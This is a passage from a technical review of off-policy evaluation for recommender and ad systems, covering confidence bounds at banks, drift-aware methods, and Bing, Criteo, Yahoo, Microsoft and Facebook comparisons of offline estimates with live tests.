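the click at this visit plus the discounted value of the best offer at the next. Each round lets the predictions look one visit further ahead. With random forests, though, the resulting policies get better and worse from round to round, so the last one may not be the best.

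The researchers split the random visits into validation and test data, with no customer in both. After each round, they turned the current predictions into a policy and computed its lower bound on the validation data. They kept the policy with the highest bound and computed a new bound for it on the test data, which had played no part in the choice.

The final comparison is less strict because it used the same test data to judge both the greedy and long-term policies, on both measures and with different amounts of random choice. A bank that picked the best result from these charts would bring back the problem of testing many candidates on the same data.

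### Reading the confidence plots

The results appear as "risk plots", with performance on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Each point on a curve gives the lower bound on performance at one confidence level, so a manager can see how much performance the data support at 70%, 90% or 95% confidence. The manager should choose a level before looking at the plot, because the guarantee applies only to a level fixed in advance, not to one lowered until the policy passes.

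Both papers show the bounds only in charts. The first bank's charts cover performance from 0.04 to 0.06. The second bank's chart covers 0 to 0.015 and stops at 90% confidence, below the usual 95%. For the second bank, the exact bound was the loosest, the t-test bound was tighter, and the bootstrap gave higher confidence than the t-test for the same performance.

A calculation with similar click rates shows roughly how large the gaps could be. Suppose that customers at the first bank click on the best offer 6% of the time and on each of the other six 4% of the time. Choosing offers at random would give a click rate of 4.3%, and a candidate policy that shows the best offer nine times in ten would give 5.8%. If half of the random visits, about 10,000, go into the test and each comes from a different customer, the t-test's 95% lower bound would typically be about 4.8%, enough to beat random choice.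 The exact bound from the Adobe experiments would be about 3.7%, so the same policy would fail and would need about 17,300 test visits to pass.

This fits the companion paper, which says that the exact bound should improve with more data and that the approximate bounds already "give clear ranking" of the policies. A newer exact method might have helped. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports much tighter intervals than the 2015 bound in a simulation, though its method covers only single decisions.

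However, an interval's narrowness is a poor reason to trust it. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) gives an example from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, where a recommendation policy's true click rate was 0.420%. A 95% interval based on a predictive model ran from 0.438% to 0.474%, entirely above the true rate. Intervals from importance weighting were about twenty times as wide but contained the true rate.

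At both banks, the greedy policy did best on clicks per visit and the long-term policy did best on clicks per visitor. The companion paper calls the improvements at the first bank "incredible" without giving a figure. These are improvements over random choice, which few customers received. The charts leave out the targeting strategy used on at least nine visits in ten, so they don't show whether either new policy would have beaten it. It would have been easy to add, because the average clicks on targeted visits estimate the strategy's value without weighting.

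Five years later, *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the researchers' work at Adobe, describes the four bank experiments again but adds no result from live customers.

### Mixing in random choice

Every candidate policy in the main experiments showed its preferred offer with probability 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 equally among the other offers. The authors explain that a candidate closer to the logging policy is easier to evaluate. They also say that their method requires policies with some randomness, but here the random logging policy already supplies it, so a candidate that always showed its preferred offer would still have valid weights. At the first bank, each visit would get a weight of 7 if the recorded offer matched that candidate's choice and 0 otherwise.

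Mixing reduces the larger weight to 6.3 and the mean squared weight from 7 to about 5.7. With 50% mixing, the mean squared weight falls to about 2.0. The bound is then closer to the estimate, but the policy is worse because it shows the preferred offer less often. The authors demonstrated this on the second bank's data with 10% and 50% mixing, and they advise using the same level when comparing two policies.

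A tighter bound doesn't necessarily make a policy more likely to pass the deployment test. With the click rates assumed above, the t-test gives these results:

| Chance of showing another offer | True click rate | Typical 95% bound from 10,000 visits | Visits needed to beat random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4,000 |
| 50% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 6,100 |

Here mixing lowers the policy's value faster than it narrows the gap, so the unmixed policy would pass with the least data. Mixing helps more with customers who return often, because their weights multiply across visits. Over five visits, the mean squared weight is about 16,800 without mixing and about 5,900 with 10% mixing. Since so few of the banks' visits were repeats, 10% mixing probably made little difference to whether a policy could pass.

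### When customers' behaviour drifts

All of these bounds assume that future customers will behave like those in the records. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, checked this assumption on three years of data from a company that used Adobe's software. They measured orders per visit instead of clicks, and evaluated the logging policy itself, so every weight was 1. Performance rose considerably over the period and differed significantly between the first 500 days and the next 500 (t-test, p < 0.005).

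The usual estimate gives all past records equal weight, so it lags behind any trend in performance. It will be too low for the next period if performance has been rising and too high if performance has been falling, even with more data of the same kind.

Thomas and colleagues propose forecasting the candidate policy's value. For each past trajectory, they compute the candidate's importance-weighted return, a rough estimate of how well it would have done at that time. They put these estimates in date order, usually averaged over short periods, and fit an ARIMA model, a standard forecasting tool that extrapolates from recent values, changes and forecast errors. They use the model's prediction for the next period in place of the overall average.

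Nobody knew the candidates' true values, so the researchers compared each prediction with the next importance-weighted estimate. The errors below therefore include both forecast error and the noise in that estimate. The hotel result comes from the 2020 survey and the others from the 2017 paper.

| Data | Error of the forecast | Error of the plain average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with strong drift | 0.00334 | 0.00681 | 51% |
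| Company with mild drift | 0.000248 | 0.000290 | 14% |
| Bank | 0.012 | 0.012 | none |
| Hotel and entertainment company | 0.025 | 0.036 | 31% |
| Simulated car that gradually loses power | 17.2 | 68.2 | 75% |

The sharpest change was in the hotel data, where the candidate's estimated click rate fell from about 10% to nearly zero and then recovered almost completely, all within several days. While the rate was low, a bound calculated from the early records would have been far too optimistic, no matter how many visits it used. The bank's data showed no detectable drift, and forecasting did no harm there.

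The forecast was compared only with an average of the entire past, which is a fairly weak baseline. An average of recent records might have removed much of the forecast's advantage. The forecasts also covered only the next short period, an hour in the hotel and bank data, whereas a bank choosing a policy for a month-long campaign would need to forecast further ahead. Because they are point forecasts with no lower bound, they cannot by themselves support a deployment test.

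### Bounds that allow for drift

According to the 2020 survey, forecasting with high confidence "in complete generality is infeasible". If behaviour can change in any way, past records cannot rule out a collapse in future performance, so any useful bound on that performance needs an assumption about how behaviour changes.

In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), Chandak, Jordan and colleagues assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time and that past actions do not affect how that performance changes. Their method, SPIN, fits such a curve to the weighted returns and extends it into the future. To estimate the uncertainty, it randomly flips the signs of the curve's errors, adds them back to the curve to make an alternative history, and produces a new forecast. Repeating this many times gives a range of forecasts and hence an approximate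 bound. The current policy's future performance is uncertain too, so a candidate passes only if its lower bound exceeds the current policy's upper bound.

They tested SPIN on a simulated recommender whose users' interests changed with the seasons, with a target error rate of 5%. At three speeds of drift, SPIN switched to a worse policy between 4.7% and 6.6% of the time. A similar test that assumed no drift did so 19.8% of the time at the slowest speed and 11.9% at the fastest. That test erred more often under slow drift because faster drift made the estimates noisier, so it approved fewer policies of any kind.

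Other methods estimate the policy's current value instead of forecasting its future value. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) divide the data into periods with known boundaries and assume that rewards are stable within each. They predict rewards from the old periods and correct the predictions with weighted data from the current one, which gives approximate confidence intervals for the current value. They found that pooling the last few periods can bias the estimate enough to make its interval invalid.

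Waudby-Smith and colleagues go furthest in allowing arbitrary outside changes while keeping an exact bound. Their intervals hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so a company can recompute them as data arrive and switch policies as soon as the bound is high enough, without the extra risk of error that repeated checks created in the Adobe experiment. But under drift, the bound applies to the candidate's average value so far. If a policy would have earned 5% in each of nine months and 3% in the tenth, that average is 4.8%, which is weak evidence about month eleven. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses the same family of intervals to find the best of several policies.

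*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses repeating patterns to estimate a policy's future value. To predict the value next Saturday, the method gives weight to past Saturdays and uses a model of rewards to adjust for other changes. Finer categories reduce bias but leave fewer records in each. In simulations, the method followed seasonal changes that an earlier regression forecast sometimes missed, but it had little advantage when the seasons explained little of the change.

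They also trained policies on a month of records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou and estimated their value on the following month. The best version of their method scored 1.67, against 1.48 for the best conventional one. The scores varied across ten runs, and if the runs were independent, this difference is smaller than its standard error. The scores are themselves off-policy estimates. The method produces point estimates, which they judge by mean squared error, so a bank that wanted a lower bound on next month's clicks would still have to rely on something like SPIN, which assumes that nothing changes suddenly.

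## Search advertising at Bing

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used recorded search pages from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to predict the effect of changing a setting in its ad auction. They then checked the prediction on live traffic where Bing had actually changed the setting. The Adobe researchers, whose work came later, never published a comparison between their predictions and live results.

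### The reserve

When someone searches on Bing, an auction decides which ads appear and where. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click. A statistical model estimates how likely the user is to click on each ad, and Bing multiplies this probability by the bid to get the ad's score. The best positions, which Bing calls the mainline, are above the search results. An ad can appear there only if its score reaches a minimum called the *reserve*. Other ads may appear in the sidebar, where fewer people notice them.

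A lower reserve puts more ads above the results. This may bring in more clicks, but too many irrelevant ads can teach people to ignore ads or drive them to another search engine. A live test can measure the effect of a new reserve, but Bottou and colleagues say such tests typically take a couple of months and require fully implementing the change.

Ordinary records can mislead about what causes clicks, as an example from Bing shows. Users clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time on 2,000 pages where the top ad had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time on 2,000 pages with a weaker top ad, so a strong top ad seemed to help the ad below it. But the result reversed when the researchers separated the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate. Users clicked on weak second ads 4.8% of the time under a strong top ad and 5.1% under a weak one. For strong second ads, the rates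 were 15.6% under a strong top ad and 18.1% under a weak one. The likely explanation is that people who want to buy something see stronger ads and also click more on all of them. Other hidden causes could reverse the result again.

### Randomising a continuous setting

Bing avoided this problem by changing the reserve at random. On each page in the experiment, it multiplied the mainline reserves by

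$$m=\rho\,e^{-\sigma^2/2+\sigma\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The average multiplier is $\rho$, and $\sigma$ controls how much it varies. Bing used $\rho=1$ and $\sigma=0.3$, so the reserve stayed the same on average and about 95% of the multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. Since the multiplier had nothing to do with the user or the query, hidden causes could not distort the comparison between high and low reserves.

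A candidate policy uses the same formula with a different average, $\rho^*$. Each page is a trajectory with one decision, and its importance weight is the probability density of the recorded multiplier under the candidate divided by its density under the logging policy. For a candidate with reserves 18% lower, the weight is about 1.6 for a page with a multiplier of 0.7 and about 0.4 for a page with a multiplier of 1.3.

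The same records can therefore be used to evaluate many different reserves, including ones that depend on the query. A reserve with no randomness is harder to evaluate, because almost no recorded multiplier would match it exactly. Bottou and colleagues suggest estimating the result at two levels of randomness, with variances $\nu$ and $2\nu$, and extrapolating to zero. If the result changes smoothly with the reserve, twice the first estimate minus the second is approximately the result with no randomness.

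### The outer and inner intervals

Adobe's method capped large weighted returns. The Bing method instead sets any weight that reaches a threshold $R$ to zero, which discards those pages. Because the researchers set $R$ to the fifth-largest weight in the same data, the intervals are approximate.

Write $y_i$ for the number of clicks on page $i$, which must lie between 0 and some maximum $M$, and $\bar w_i$ for the page's weight after discarding. The method computes two averages:

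$$\hat Y=\frac1n\sum_i y_i\bar w_i,\qquad \hat W=\frac1n\sum_i \bar w_i.$$

The *outer interval* is $\hat Y\pm\epsilon$ and accounts for sampling error. For 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is about $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted clicks. The formula printed in the paper omits the division by $\sqrt n$. The researchers also give a more conservative version based on Maurer and Pontil's inequality, which Adobe later used.

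The *inner interval* covers what the discarded pages could hide. The original weights average 1, so if the remaining weights average 0.97, about 3% of the candidate's pages would have multipliers in the discarded range. Each of those pages could get anything from no clicks to $M$ clicks. The candidate's true value, $Y^*$, could therefore be higher than the average without those pages by up to $M(1-\hat W)$, plus a small allowance $\xi$ for sampling error in $\hat W$. The two intervals together give

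$$\hat Y-\epsilon\;\le\;Y^*\;\le\;\hat Y+\epsilon+M(1-\hat W+\xi).$$

The lower end treats the discarded pages as having no clicks. A deployment test would compare this end with the baseline. The upper end shows how good the candidate could be if the pages the experiment barely explored did as well as possible.

If the outer interval is too wide, the engineer should collect more data with the same experiment. If the inner interval is too wide, it is better to change the randomisation so that the experiment covers more of the reserves the candidate would use.

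A calculation with the Bing experiment's settings shows the difference. Suppose that each page can get at most one click, that 5% of pages get one, and that the reserve has little effect on these rates. With 22 million pages and the threshold at its typical value, the table below shows roughly what the intervals would be as percentages of the click rate. The last column leaves out $\xi$.

| Candidate's average reserve | Sampling error (outer) | Most that discarded pages could add (inner) |
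|---|---|---|
| 18% lower | ±0.2% | 0.01% |
| 50% lower | ±2% | 6% |
| 60% lower | ±8% | 47% |

For the 60% cut, collecting four times as many pages would reduce the last figure only from 47% to about 24%. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.5 for both policies would reduce it to about 1% with no extra pages, but more users would see pages with unusual reserves.

### The prediction and the live result

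The experiment recorded 22 million search result pages over five consecutive weeks. The researchers used these pages to predict how different reserves would affect the number of mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page. During the same weeks, Bing reduced the mainline reserves by about 18% on a second, equally large share of its traffic. Bottou and colleagues report that the predictions matched the live measurements "with high accuracy" on all three metrics.

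The widths of the 95% intervals appear only in charts. The inner intervals widened sharply once the candidate's reserves were outside the range tested in the experiment. Revenue was harder to predict than clicks because a few very competitive queries have high prices.

This is evidence that the method works, but the case was fairly easy. An 18% cut is well within the explored range. The mean squared weight was about 1.55, so the 22 million pages gave about as much information as 14 million pages recorded under the candidate. The prediction and the live measurement also covered the same weeks, so the comparison does not show how well old records predict future results.

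The experiment also does not show how people would react over time. Bing assigned individual page views to the experiment regardless of who was searching, so the same person could see a lower reserve on one search and the usual one on the next. This suits the method, which assumes that one page does not affect another, but as a result neither the prediction nor the live measurement captures users gradually learning to ignore ads. Advertisers may also adjust their bids after a permanent change. The researchers propose a way to estimate how advertisers would respond to very small changes, but do not test it on live traffic.

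The randomisation slightly increased the number of mainline ads compared with a third share of traffic that ran on the unmodified system. The differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

The researchers also got narrower intervals from the same data. Many different reserves produce the same page, and users see only the page. The weight can therefore compare how likely each policy was to produce that page, instead of how likely it was to draw that exact multiplier. If no ads were eligible, every reserve gives the same empty result and the weight is 1. Weighting by page greatly narrowed the inner intervals for ads and clicks. For revenue, the weight must also account for the prices of the clicked ads.

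### Who made the decision

Bottou and colleagues give no rule for releasing a new reserve. They present the estimates and intervals as information for the system's designers, and report no case where an interval alone decided a release.

In a second experiment, Bing recorded 12 million pages over four weeks while randomising both the reserve and the influence of predicted click rates on ad scores. An algorithm then looked for the best combination of these settings for each group of queries. It aimed to maximise the estimated value of the ads to advertisers rather than Bing's own revenue, because maximising revenue might simply have raised prices. It also had to keep the average number of mainline ads within a limit.

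For each combination, the algorithm maximised the estimate $\hat Y$ after discarding the large weights. Discarded pages count as zero, which guards against settings that the experiment barely explored. The algorithm does not subtract the sampling error $\epsilon$, so $\hat Y$ is a point estimate rather than a full lower confidence bound. The researchers separately derive wider intervals that hold for all the settings at once. They report no live result for the settings the algorithm chose.

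### Later tests at Microsoft

Li, Chen and colleagues went on to test a policy chosen using records in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014). They studied a commercial search engine's spelling corrector, which decides which alternative versions of a query to search for. For a week in late 2013, the engine always included the top-ranked version and added others at random, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. This produced about 15 million records.

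Another policy ran live in the same week, and its predicted daily click rates did not differ significantly from the real ones. Predictions that ignored the importance weights were much less accurate. The researchers then used offline estimates from a similar set of records to choose a new model, which significantly outperformed the existing one in a two-week live test. They do not mention requiring a lower bound to exceed a baseline. They preferred the normal approximation for their confidence intervals to Bottou and colleagues' more cautious formulas, and resampling the data 1,000 times gave a distribution close to normal.

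Li and colleagues also stress checking that the recorded probabilities are right. One simple check compares how often the system took each action with how often the recorded probabilities imply it should have. With such checks, they found errors in earlier versions of their data collection.

In *Toward Predicting the Outcome of an A/B Experiment for Search Relevance*, Li, Kim and Zitouni (2015) avoided deliberate randomisation by using the natural changes over time in a search engine's results for the same query. They used the frequency of each results page as its logging probability. This adds almost no expense, but the results may have changed for a reason that also affected clicks, such as breaking news. One version of their method, built for testing, used the mix of queries from the test period itself, which a company would not know in advance.

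Bing later relied heavily on a simulator that replays recorded auctions with new settings and predicts the clicks. *Genie* (Bayir, Xu and colleagues, 2018) compared the simulator with importance weighting over five rounds of tuning in April and May 2018. In each round, engineers chose settings using importance weighting and tried them on live traffic. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual changes, in percentage points.

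| Method and records used | Clicks | Mainline ads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting, earlier records | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.27 |
| Simulator, earlier records | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| Importance weighting, same period as the live test | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Simulator, same period as the live test | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

Both methods did better with records from the same period as the live test. A real forecast has to use earlier records, which can quickly go out of date because other teams keep changing the ad system. Bayir and colleagues explain that such a change can force engineers to restart a randomised experiment, whereas the simulator can replay old auctions with the new code.

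These errors are small in absolute terms but can exceed the effect that engineers want to detect. In a separate live test of new settings, mainline ads rose by 4.74% and clicks by 0.14%. The simulator had used the previous week's records to predict rises of 5.33% and 0.04%. It correctly predicted that both would rise, but it predicted less than a third of the rise in clicks.

### Thirty-nine tests at Criteo

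The largest comparison comes from the advertising company Criteo, which shows people personalised product recommendations in ads. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compared offline predictions with the results of 39 live tests that covered a few hundred billion recommendations.

Criteo's policies choose a ranked list of products, which makes the weights much larger than at Bing. Choosing five products in order from 100 gives about nine billion possible lists. In one production test, the researchers looked for a cap on the weights that would let them detect a 1% improvement. The variance was low enough only with a cap below about 100, but guaranteeing a small enough bias required a cap above $10^{23}$. No cap gave an interval narrow enough to decide which policy was better.

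They therefore tried to correct the bias instead of allowing for the worst case. The simplest correction is weighted importance sampling with capped weights, which assumes that the missing part of the candidate's behaviour performs like the rest. The estimate can be wrong when the candidate mainly changes what the best customers see. In their invented example, a candidate raises average performance from 1.9 to 2.1 but gets an estimate of 1.8, because the cap removes more of the data on those customers. Their better methods make the correction within groups of similar situations, or separately for each situation.

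| Estimator, with weights capped at 100 | Correlation with live results | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One overall correction | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Correction within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Correction for each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

These figures are uncertain because there were only 39 tests. The margin of error is about 0.13 either way for the best correlation and about 13 percentage points for the 56%. Even so, the best method was wrong in roughly 44% of the cases where it predicted an improvement, so a company could not safely release policies based on its predictions alone.

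Gilotte and colleagues consider this acceptable because they use the predictions to decide what to test live. A false alarm wastes one live test, but a missed improvement may never reach users. For the deployment test, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every improvement, so an uncorrected capped estimate, which tends to be too low, suits it better.

### Recent evidence

Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Determinism*, studied ad auctions at the South Korean company NAVER, where the ad with the highest score always wins. Without randomness, standard importance weighting can never give a candidate policy a higher value than the logging policy, because it counts zero clicks whenever the two choose different ads. The researchers estimate each ad's chance of winning from the distribution of competing scores and use these estimates in place of real probabilities. The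 method therefore depends on an approximation that would be unnecessary with randomised records.

In a two-week live test of two click-prediction models, the method correctly predicted whether the new model would raise or lower the click rate 92.9% of the time. That figure matches 13 of 14 days and covers only one pair of models. A simpler method scored 78.6%, or 11 of 14 days. Both methods had a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points in the predicted change, and the correlation between the first method's predictions and the daily results was 0.65.

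In a simulation, the method correctly predicted that all six candidates would beat the logging policy, but this was easy because their true click rates were 35% to 42% higher than the logging policy's. The method did not help to rank the six, as the correlation between predicted and true improvements was −0.11.

NAVER nevertheless uses the estimates to decide which models get a live test. One model passed this screening, completed its live test and was deployed in August 2025. NAVER did not run a live test of another model because its point estimate was low, so nobody can tell whether that decision was right.

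*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that offline scores broadly agreed with live tests on the direction of change in four deployment decisions. The scores came from learned models rather than importance weights, and the paper does not claim that they are unbiased estimates of live performance.

Importance weighting can also make live tests more accurate. If two policies often make the same choices, data from users assigned to one policy can also help evaluate the other. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses this overlap to substantially reduce the error of a standard live test when the policies are similar. Without useful overlap, the method gives the usual difference between the two groups' averages.

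## News, notification and product recommendation

Recommendation is nearly the same problem as advertising, but the items change faster, and a new policy might show some that are too recent to appear in any logged data.

### Replaying random choices at Yahoo

In 2009, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page highlighted one of about 20 news articles, and editors refreshed the pool every hour. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, wanted to test new ways of choosing the highlighted article. They used the records of visitors for whom Yahoo had chosen it at random. Their replay method, which *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) had already sketched, goes through these visits in order:

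- If the candidate policy would have shown the article that the visitor saw, replay keeps the visit and counts any click.
- Otherwise, replay skips the visit.

The candidate's estimated click rate is the number of clicks on the kept visits divided by the number of kept visits.

With $K$ articles available, a random choice matches the candidate policy's choice with probability $1/K$, whoever the visitor is. The visits kept, where the two choices match, are therefore a fair sample of all visits, and each of those visitors saw what the candidate would have shown. For a fixed policy, averaging over the kept visits is the same as weighted importance sampling with a weight of $K$ for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

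Replay can also evaluate a candidate that keeps learning as it runs. The candidate learns only from kept visits, because on a live website it would receive responses only to the articles it had shown. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of kept visits is exactly as likely in replay as in live use.

A single replay of a learning algorithm can still give an estimate far from the algorithm's average performance. In one counterexample, an algorithm picks one of two articles based on its first visitor and shows that article forever. One article always gets a click and the other never does. The algorithm averages 0.5 clicks per visit across runs, but each run gives 0 or 1, however many visits it covers.

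For the main test, Yahoo recorded about 40 million visits from 1 to 10 November 2009 in which it chose the article at random. Replay keeps only the visits where the policy being evaluated would have chosen the same article, which is about two million when there are 20 articles. During the same ten days, Yahoo showed another group of visitors the article with the highest estimated click rate, updating the estimates every five minutes. Li and colleagues replayed this policy on the random data and compared the resulting estimate with the live click rate. They describe the two as "very close" on each day. The rates for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views also matched well. The results appear only in charts, and Yahoo rescaled the click rates to keep the true ones secret.

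To correct the comparison, the researchers counted a person's consecutive views of one article as a single visit. Visitors in the live group often saw the same leading article repeatedly, which may have made them less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random group usually saw a different article each time.

These estimates were reported without confidence bounds, but the data would have supported tight ones. If visitors clicked on 4% of the candidate's articles, a 95% lower bound from the normal approximation would be about 0.6% below the estimate in relative terms. The exact capped bound from the Adobe experiments would be about 1% below. Repeat visits by the same people would widen both gaps somewhat.

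Real websites also have rules that are not in the records. Yahoo sometimes forced an article into the panel for a set time, which changed live click rates from day to day. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the ratio of the replay estimate to the live rate for three learning policies. If the rules affect all policies equally, the three ratios should be the same on any given day.

For two simple policies, the ratios moved together over 16 days in May 2009, with a slope of 1.019. For a simple policy and a personalised one, the slope over 18 days in 2010 was 1.113. If the fitted line passes through the origin, replay overestimated one of these two policies relative to the other by about 11%. The researchers conclude that replay compares policies reliably, but an 11% error could easily reverse a close comparison. In another of their replays, on about four million visits from May 2009, a personalised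 algorithm beat its non-personalised counterpart by only 4%.

All these policies were already running on live visitors when the researchers evaluated them, so nobody used a bound or a point estimate to decide whether to release them.

### Recording probabilities at Microsoft

Few websites would show random articles to enough visitors to collect 40 million records. *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which instead makes some choices at random during normal operation. On the MSN homepage, the service followed its current policy 67% of the time and picked an article at random the other 33%. For every decision, it recorded the situation, the article, the reward and the probability of picking that article.

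The service scores candidates by plain importance weighting. With 20 articles, the current policy's choice has a probability of about 69%, so a visit where the candidate agrees with that choice has a weight of 1.5. Every other article has a probability of 1.65%, which gives a weight of 61.

Such records are more informative than Yahoo's about small changes to the current policy and less informative about large ones. The mean squared weight is about 13 for a candidate policy that agrees with the current one on 80% of visits, and 61 for one that never agrees. Under Yahoo's uniform choice, it is 20 for both.

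One set of records can serve for many candidates. Agarwal and colleagues give confidence intervals that hold for $M$ policies at once, with a width proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{\epsilon N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of records and $\epsilon$ the smallest probability of any action. Since the number of policies enters only through a logarithm, a million candidates need about 5.6 times as much data as one candidate for the same width at $\delta=0.05$. Widening the intervals in this way is an alternative to keeping separate test data for a single candidate.

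Off-policy evaluation depends on correct records, and Agarwal and colleagues had seen production systems corrupt them in several ways. They reproduced five errors on a day of MSN data. They introduced each error separately into 80% of the records, trained a policy on those records, and compared its estimated performance on them with its estimated performance on the 20% left correct.

| Error in the training records | Factor between the two estimates |
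|---|---|
| Clicks on the two most popular articles arrive before other clicks | 1.3 |
| Editors replace 10% of the choices, but the old probabilities stay in the record | 3.0 |
| A feature identifies the article that the service chose | 8.7 |
| 20% of browsing histories revert to default values | 1.2 |
| Demographic data are missing | 2.4 |
| None | at most 1.05 |

Editors' changes distort the estimate so much because it divides each click by the recorded probability. Suppose the service draws an article with 1.65% probability and an editor replaces it with a popular one. If the record pairs the popular article with the old probability, each click on it counts 61 times.

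The third error is worse still, probably because the policy learns to pick whichever article the feature identifies. It then matches the logged choice in every training record, including those with the largest weights, and looks far better than it is. The feature is not available for real visitors, because the service has not yet chosen an article for them.

The Decision Service guards against these errors by recording the situation, choice and probability at the moment of the decision, before editors or other programs can change anything. It also waits the same length of time for every reward (ten minutes on MSN).

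The last row of the table compares two estimates from the same day's records, so it doesn't show how well the estimates predict live results. Agarwal and colleagues publish no direct comparison of estimated and live results for MSN. The closest available comparison is between an estimate from one full day of records and a live test in December 2015. On the recorded day, the learned policy overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 decisions and finished an estimated 42% ahead. In the live test, the daily improvement over the editors ranged from 18% to 55%. The estimate falls within that range, but the two results cover different periods.

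The release depended on the results of a two-week live test. The click rate rose by more than 25% in one section of the homepage and by 5.3% in another section with ten times the traffic. Sessions per user and session length held steady or improved. MSN made the service its default for logged-in users in early 2016, and Microsoft's project web page, *Multiworld Testing*, lists the deployment at 100% of traffic.

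A high-confidence bound on the performance of any one version of MSN's news policy would quickly have gone out of date. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it, without updates, on the next two. It achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on the same day's data on the second day, and only 46% on the third. If a freshly trained policy beats the editors by 42% every day, the old one would be about 4% ahead of them on the second day and 35% behind on the third. The service therefore keeps training the policy, and MSN received a new version every five minutes.

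An offline estimate helped decide one release at Microsoft. When a virtual machine in its Azure cloud stopped responding, the existing policy always waited ten minutes before moving the work elsewhere. The researchers could therefore tell from the records what would have happened after any shorter wait, without using importance weights. They estimated that a learned policy would cut wasted time by 19%, and judged this point estimate good enough to go ahead with production.

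### Facebook's notification policies

A notification sent today can affect whether someone opens the app next week, so the decisions form a sequence. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's software for learning policies for such decisions. Facebook's earlier system scored each notification by the predicted chance of a click or other interaction, which missed longer-term effects.

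The new policy predicts the long-term reward of sending a notification and of dropping it, much as the bank policies did for offers. It sends the notification if the predicted reward of sending exceeds that of dropping by more than a threshold. The reward includes activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. A controller adjusts the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's.

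While training a policy, Horizon computes six estimates of its value from existing records. The simplest, called the direct method, trains a model $\hat q(s,a)$ to predict the reward of each action and averages the predictions for the candidate's actions. If the model is wrong, the estimate is biased. The second estimate uses importance weights, and the third combines both approaches:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi_c(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

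The first part is the direct method, and the second uses weighted records to correct the model's errors. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because its bias is small if either the recorded probabilities or the predictions are accurate. Its estimates usually vary less than those from importance weighting alone.

These three estimates treat each decision separately, so they ignore how one notification affects later situations. Facebook replaced the old system because of those later effects. The other three estimates use whole sequences of decisions. Two extend the doubly robust estimator, and the third, MAGIC, blends that estimator with model predictions to minimise the expected squared error.

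Horizon's six methods all give point estimates. In an example from real Facebook data, they predicted 1.5 to 1.8 times as much total reward as the logging policy had earned. The estimates rose as training went on, but they can be too high because Horizon computes them from records it samples during training, so the same data shape both the policy and its estimated reward. The spread between the methods doesn't measure this error, because all six use the same records.

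In a live test, the notification policy matched the old system at first, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on its own results. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions, and Facebook replaced the old system for certain types of notification. A similar policy for people who manage Facebook pages improved daily, weekly and monthly metrics without reducing the quality of notifications. Gauci and colleagues don't give effect sizes for either policy or say whether the prediction of 1.5 to 1.8 was for notifications. If it was, the initial live results suggest that it was too optimistic, at least for the first version of the policy.

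Gauci and colleagues present the offline scores as a way to search through many models without testing each one live. They don't report that a score decided a release. As far as their account shows, Facebook's staff decided what to release after seeing live results.

### Offline checks without published bounds

Companies still mostly use offline evaluation to choose what to test live, as Criteo did. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes a funnel in which offline estimates eliminate most candidates and only a few reach a live experiment. It proposes using a language model to judge which of two recommendation lists a user would prefer. This would improve the offline stage but not replace the live test.

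*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses offline estimates from past live-test records to decide whether a learning policy is worth deploying and to choose a strong candidate from a fixed set. It recommends using more logged data or controlled live experiments to check how robust these decisions are.

There seems to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 of a company releasing a recommender because a lower confidence bound was above the baseline. Some companies may compute bounds internally, but they tend to publish point estimates and live results, as NAVER did for its ad models.

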